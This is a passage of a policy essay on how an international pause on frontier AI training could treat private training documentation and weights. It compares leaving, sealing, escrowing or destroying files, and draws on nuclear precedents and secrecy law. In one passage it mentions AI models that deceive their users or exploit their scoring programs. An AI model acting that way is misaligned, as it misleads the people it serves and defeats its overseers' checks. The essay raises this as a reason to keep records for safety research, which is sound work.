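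The formula for r is probably too pessimistic about the middle years, because it makes readability fall in proportion to skill, whereas one expert can answer questions for a whole team. The laser laboratories in Collins's study often needed just one contact with a group that had succeeded. If 5 percent of the original skill is enough to make the whole record readable, the efforts in the example would match those for k = 1 for almost fifteen years, since practitioners still have that much skill until then. Once the last few experts left, the efforts could quickly jump to those for a much lower k.

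The 2037 team is already past that point. With a maintained record, it needs 100 × (1 − 0.7k) team-months, so it can finish in the 36 it has only if k is at least 0.91. Practice can raise k, because engineers who have trained small models and found faults in them will understand more of what they read. If ten team-months of practice raised k from 0.5 to 0.8, the remaining work would fall from 65 team-months to 44, a net saving of 11 team-months. The team would still miss its deadline, but a pause that allowed small training runs would let engineers do much of this practice before their three years began.

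## Sealing, escrowing or destroying training documentation

Much of the written know-how belongs to private companies, so a pause agreement could determine who may read it and whether it survives. The most detailed public draft of such an agreement has no rule on either.

### What MIRI's draft agreement covers

Researchers at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. The proposed agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and limit further training of older models to 10²³. DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴, would have been too large. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each run above 10²² on site before it began, but smaller runs would need no permission. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen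 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

Article VIII also limits research, because better methods would let a small training run produce what once took a large one. It covers major improvements to general-purpose training methods, ways to train outside monitored facilities, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A technical body would divide this research into controlled work, which governments would monitor, and banned work, which they would have to stop. Governments also could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research.

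Under Article IX, the United States and China could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their jobs, and place auditors in high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories. MIRI thinks this may be feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

None of the fifteen articles requires anyone to keep, seal or destroy existing training documents, code or weights. The ban on publishing might cover some of them. A company that released a secret method for training models far more cheaply would presumably break that ban, but no rule would stop it from keeping the method on its own server.

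A few of the draft's provisions come close to controlling training documentation. Before an approved run, the developer must show inspectors its code and data under supervision, with safeguards against copying, and the inspectors may not take storage devices away. Researchers who accidentally discover a restricted method would report it through a secure system meant to keep such discoveries from spreading. A country that leaves the agreement must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its chip clusters and other "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI means artificial superintelligence). The draft's example of such an asset is chip-making equipment. If an archive of training documents doesn't count, the country would keep all its written know-how.

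The agreement in MIRI's November draft would also create new records, because its technical body would collect information on every approved run and pass all of it to the United States and China. The two rivals would each accumulate a collection of the best permitted methods, though the draft limits the harm by allowing only approved techniques in monitored runs. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version of the same plan, has nearly the opposite rule. Its agency keeps such information to itself unless it finds a violation.

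### Destroying the weights but not the recipe

The September 2026 proposal for a breakout time of two to three years goes further than MIRI on existing models. Its author would destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, though he calls this a gut instinct. He argues that strong models speed up the development of their successors and that rivals can copy the strong models' answers. If someone later leaked a more efficient training method, the authority supervising the pause could order the strongest remaining model destroyed to restore the safety margin.

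The author accepts that this can set developers back only as far as the best open-weight model. He doesn't discuss documents, which is a serious gap. A developer that deletes the weights but keeps the code, data and settings can remake the model in one training run, which takes perhaps three months. One that deletes the recipe but keeps the weights can use the old model to write training data for a new one. An agreement would have to cover both the weights and the recipe to gain much time.

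### When destroying documents buys time

Under the earlier rule, breakout time is the time needed to assemble chips or to relearn the craft, whichever is longer, plus the length of the training run. Suppose a team without practitioners needs 12 months to assemble its chips and three months for the run. If relearning the craft takes 30 months with private files and 50 months without them, losing the files lengthens the team's breakout time from 33 months to 53.

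Destroying the files delays a restart less while people still remember the work. If practitioners' skill fades by about 18 percent a year, as in the earlier illustration, former staff one year into the pause would need about five months to recover the craft with the files and nine without. Both are shorter than the 12 months needed for the chips, so destroying the files would add no delay. After ten years, it would add about 17 months. Early in a pause, staff could also rewrite much of what they had lost, as the British scientists from Los Alamos tried to do after the war.

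A long enough chip shortage can make the documents irrelevant to breakout time. MIRI's conference paper on the agreement estimates that if governments decommissioned the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. If the chips take ten years and the training run takes three months, breakout takes 123 months whether relearning takes 30 months or 50, because relearning would finish before the chips were ready.

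MIRI's draft leaves the chips in place, but a newer plan would replace them. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two researchers explain the "hardwired" pause of about ten years proposed in their October 2026 paper. Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. The researchers' own article in Mint, *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, adds that the old training chips would be phased out as production of the new ones grew. Under this plan, destroying documents would add little to breakout time unless somebody hid a large stock of old chips, though it would still make an authorised restart harder.

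### Four options for private files

| Option | Breakout time if everyone complies | What inspectors could confirm | If the pause ends | If one party cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave files with their owners | Shortest | Nothing about the files | Each owner uses what it has kept | The others still have their own files |
| Seal them on site | Almost as short, but with a warning | The seal is intact and the files are unchanged | Inspectors remove the seals | Breaking a seal raises an alarm, but using a hidden copy doesn't |
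| Place them in escrow | Longer | The deposited copy is unchanged, and who has opened it | Several parties agree to release it | The others can release it to catch up, if enough of them agree |
| Destroy them | Longest | Particular copies no longer exist | Everyone starts from public documents and memory | Only the cheat still has files |

Leaving the files alone costs governments nothing, but it may not preserve them. A company that can no longer train large models has little reason to pay to maintain its training records. It might delete them to save money, or go bankrupt and sell them.

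To seal files on site, a developer would move them to storage with no network connection, in a room with cameras and tamper-evident seals. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras for nuclear inspections, according to MIRI's draft. Inspectors would calculate a checksum for every file at the start and could repeat the calculation later without reading the contents. Matching checksums would show that nobody had altered the files, but not that the archive was complete when sealed. Having outside engineers attempt a trial rebuild from the archive would partly test its completeness.

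A government that decided to break the pause could enter the sealed room within an hour, so sealing provides a warning but hardly any delay. Inspectors would also have to open the room from time to time so that staff could replace old disks and test the code.

Escrow adds delay because the owner gives up the files, or at least the ability to read them. A custodian holds an encrypted copy, and several parties hold parts of the key. Finke describes proposals to apply a similar idea to AI infrastructure. Signatories would hold keys to one another's systems, and each could halt development by withholding its key.

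A method called secret sharing can divide a key so that some of the holders, but not too few, can rebuild it. Suppose the secret is 7, and the organisers hide it in the line

y = 7 + 3x.

They give one party the point (1, 10), another the point (2, 13) and a third the point (3, 16). Any two parties can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One party alone can't, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Practical systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, and use a curve instead of a line when more than two parties must agree.

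Requiring more holders to open the archive makes theft harder but raises the chance that it can never be opened. Suppose there are five holders, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of losing its part or refusing to cooperate. If any three can open the archive, the chance that nobody can ever open it is about 6 percent. If all five must agree, it is 67 percent. If a thief has an independent 10 percent chance of getting each part, the chance of getting enough to open the archive is just under 1 percent when three parts are needed and 41 percent when one is enough. Allied governments may act together, so the real chances might not be independent.

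Keys work less well for documents than for chips. A party can shut a data centre down again by withholding its key, but it can't make people forget what they have read or delete copies they have made. Custodians also make mistakes. In 2006 the US government put captured Iraqi documents on a public website, including accounts of Iraq's nuclear bomb research before 1991, and closed the site only after weapons experts complained.

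### Proving that no copy remains

Every option except leaving the files alone depends on there being no hidden copies. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors oversee the destruction of chips and the owner files a certificate. This can work because each chip is a separate object that inspectors can count. Copies of a file are identical, however, and watching someone delete one gives no evidence about whether others exist.

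Copies of training files are also easy to hide. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1.6 terabytes and fits on a portable disk. Documents and code usually need much less space. Linwei Ding copied Google's files for about a year. If a laboratory's files exist in twenty places, and inspectors have an independent 95 percent chance of finding each copy, they have only a 36 percent chance of finding all twenty.

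Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a secret data centre than a secret disk, because more people know about it. If each person who knows about a violation has a 1 percent chance per year of reporting it, a secret shared by 200 people will almost certainly be reported within ten years, while one shared by three has a 74 percent chance of going unreported. Inspectors can improve their odds by checking backup systems and access logs before staff leave, and MIRI's draft would offer whistleblowers asylum, but these measures can't provide the kind of proof that counting chips can.

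This weakness gives even honest parties a reason to cheat. A government that expects its rival to hide a copy will be reluctant to destroy its only copy. Escrow reduces this reluctance, because a government that gives up its files can still get them back if its rival breaks the agreement.

### What South Africa, Iran and Iraq did with their papers

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and decided in 1990 to give them up. Engineers took the bombs apart, and the government destroyed the design and manufacturing documents before President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993. IAEA inspectors, who had been checking the country's declared nuclear sites since 1991, then had to confirm without those documents that the weapons programme had ended.

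The operating records of South Africa's uranium enrichment plant had survived, and the inspectors relied heavily on them. The records let them estimate how much weapons-grade uranium the plant had produced and compare that with the amount in storage. They also interviewed staff and visited former weapons sites. They found no sign that South Africa had kept parts of its bombs, but they could not rule out that an engineer had kept a drawing.

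South Africa's case shows that destroying design files need not prevent verification if the nuclear material can still be counted and the government cooperates. For AI, inspectors would count chips instead of uranium. An agreement could require AI companies to destroy training recipes but keep records of what each cluster had been doing, much as South Africa destroyed its bomb designs but kept its plant records.

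Iran kept the files from its coordinated nuclear weapons programme after the programme stopped in 2003. In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took about 55,000 pages of documents and another 55,000 digital files. The 2015 nuclear deal prohibited several kinds of weapons design work but had no procedure for old documents. Iranian officials called the material fake, but the IAEA pressed Iran for access to several undeclared places connected with the old programme and found traces of uranium at some of them.

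The archive would have given Iran a head start if it had resumed the programme, but it also gave inspectors leads they might otherwise have missed. The archive also harmed the agreement politically. Israel's prime minister presented it as proof that Iran had lied, and the United States left the deal eight days later, although President Trump had long opposed it.

Iraq hid papers from inspectors who had much stronger powers. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to disclose its weapons programmes. In September 1991, inspectors found nuclear documents in Baghdad, and Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a car park for four days because they refused to give the documents back. In August 1995, after the former head of the weapons programmes defected, officials led inspectors to a chicken farm where they found more than half a million pages. The scientist Mahdi Obeidi had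 also buried centrifuge drawings and parts in his garden in 1991, and they stayed there until he dug them up in 2003.

Iraq destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 without inspectors present, and later couldn't prove it had done so. Doubts about the missing weapons helped the American government argue for the 2003 invasion. Its investigators found no stockpiles afterward. A developer that deletes its files without witnesses could face similar suspicion for as long as the pause lasts.

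### The case for keeping records

Safety researchers would need training records during a pause. MIRI's draft suggests that governments might lift its restrictions once the field had shown for several years that it could solve problems in making AI systems follow human intentions. Much of that research would have to use existing models. Researchers may need a model's training data, checkpoints and the rewards it received to learn why it deceives its users or exploits its scoring program.

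Inspectors would also need records. The draft treats a new training method in a monitored run as evidence of forbidden research, but a developer could claim it had used the method privately before the pause. A sealed archive with dated checksums would help settle the question, but a developer that had destroyed its files could neither prove nor disprove the claim.

Keeping records would also make a restart fairer and probably safer. The draft mentions a globally monitored project as one possible condition for resuming development. Without a shared archive, the project's members would depend on the country that still had the most former staff, or on whoever had secretly kept files.

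The argument for destruction is strongest if governments doubt that a pause will end in an orderly way. A destroyed archive can't be stolen, and if the agreement collapses, everyone starts further from the frontier. Because secret methods may be two to ten times as efficient as public ones, a breakout team without them could need much more computing time. But this benefit matters mainly under an agreement that leaves training chips available, and it disappears if the party most likely to cheat has kept a copy.

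Keeping only the safety records would be difficult because they are hard to separate from the rest. For example, a report on an unstable run explains how the fault endangered the model and how the engineers stabilised it. A supervised research team could read such reports inside the sealed facility and take out only conclusions that a reviewer had approved. For most private files, this kind of limited-access escrow seems better than destruction because it provides some delay and keeps an orderly restart possible.

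### Restricted data and the *Progressive* case

To control private files, governments would need legal powers over information they didn't produce. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a precedent. It made information about nuclear weapons and the production of their materials secret from the moment of its creation, even if a private person worked it out. Such "restricted data" stays secret unless officials decide to release it. A similar law for AI could cover a company's training notes without officials first having to read and classify them.

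MIRI's draft cites this law as a model but notes that American courts have never settled whether it is constitutional. Their best chance came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews.

In March a federal judge blocked *The Progressive* from publishing Morland's article. During the dispute, people opposed to the ban found weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put them by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information as the article. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article in its November issue.

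The law delayed publication by about six months but did not prevent it. By going to court, the government also confirmed that Morland's account was close to the truth. An AI secrecy law would probably work better against a laboratory that wanted to obey it than against an outsider determined to publish.

The draft also mentions that the United States controlled encryption software as a weapon until 1996. The controls did not stop Philip Zimmermann's encryption program PGP, which appeared in 1991, from soon spreading abroad. MIRI says its precedents show only that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures will work.

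### Withdrawing published work

Sealing or destroying private files leaves the public record untouched. In the example above, relearning took 50 months without private files. It might take 100 months without any documents at all, so the public papers and code would still save 50 months.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, suggests that governments may need to restrict the publication of dangerous training methods, and asks how they could limit the spread of secrets that are already out. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that once powerful weights or crucial methods reach the public, preventing their use becomes very difficult. MIRI's draft takes the same view of open weights, and does not try to stop people from using them but focuses on preventing large amounts of further training.

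Past attempts suggest that material is hard to withdraw once it has been released. After the September 11 attacks, Los Alamos removed thousands of unclassified technical reports from its public website. Two researchers had already saved many of them, and the Federation of American Scientists put them back online. In March 2023 somebody leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which the company had given only to approved researchers. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model continued to circulate. Even if a government recovered 99.9 percent of 10,000 copies of a paper, ten would remain.

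Withdrawal could work better for material that few people have stored. A training set of 6 trillion tokens is about 24 terabytes at four bytes per token, so most people who use it don't keep a full copy. If the main hosts deleted such datasets, along with the long series of checkpoints that fully open projects publish, a team in 2037 might be unable to find them. But a government planning to break the pause could download everything during the negotiations. Withdrawal would mostly hurt universities and any lawful restart, and an official list of withdrawn works would show a thief which ones were worth looking for.

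Neglect might lower the baseline of public know-how more than a recall would. In the earlier illustration, ten years of neglect nearly doubled the rebuild effort for a team with no practitioners. Governments could get part of this effect by ending support for the large-scale parts of public training frameworks, but their own engineers would face the same broken code when the pause ended.
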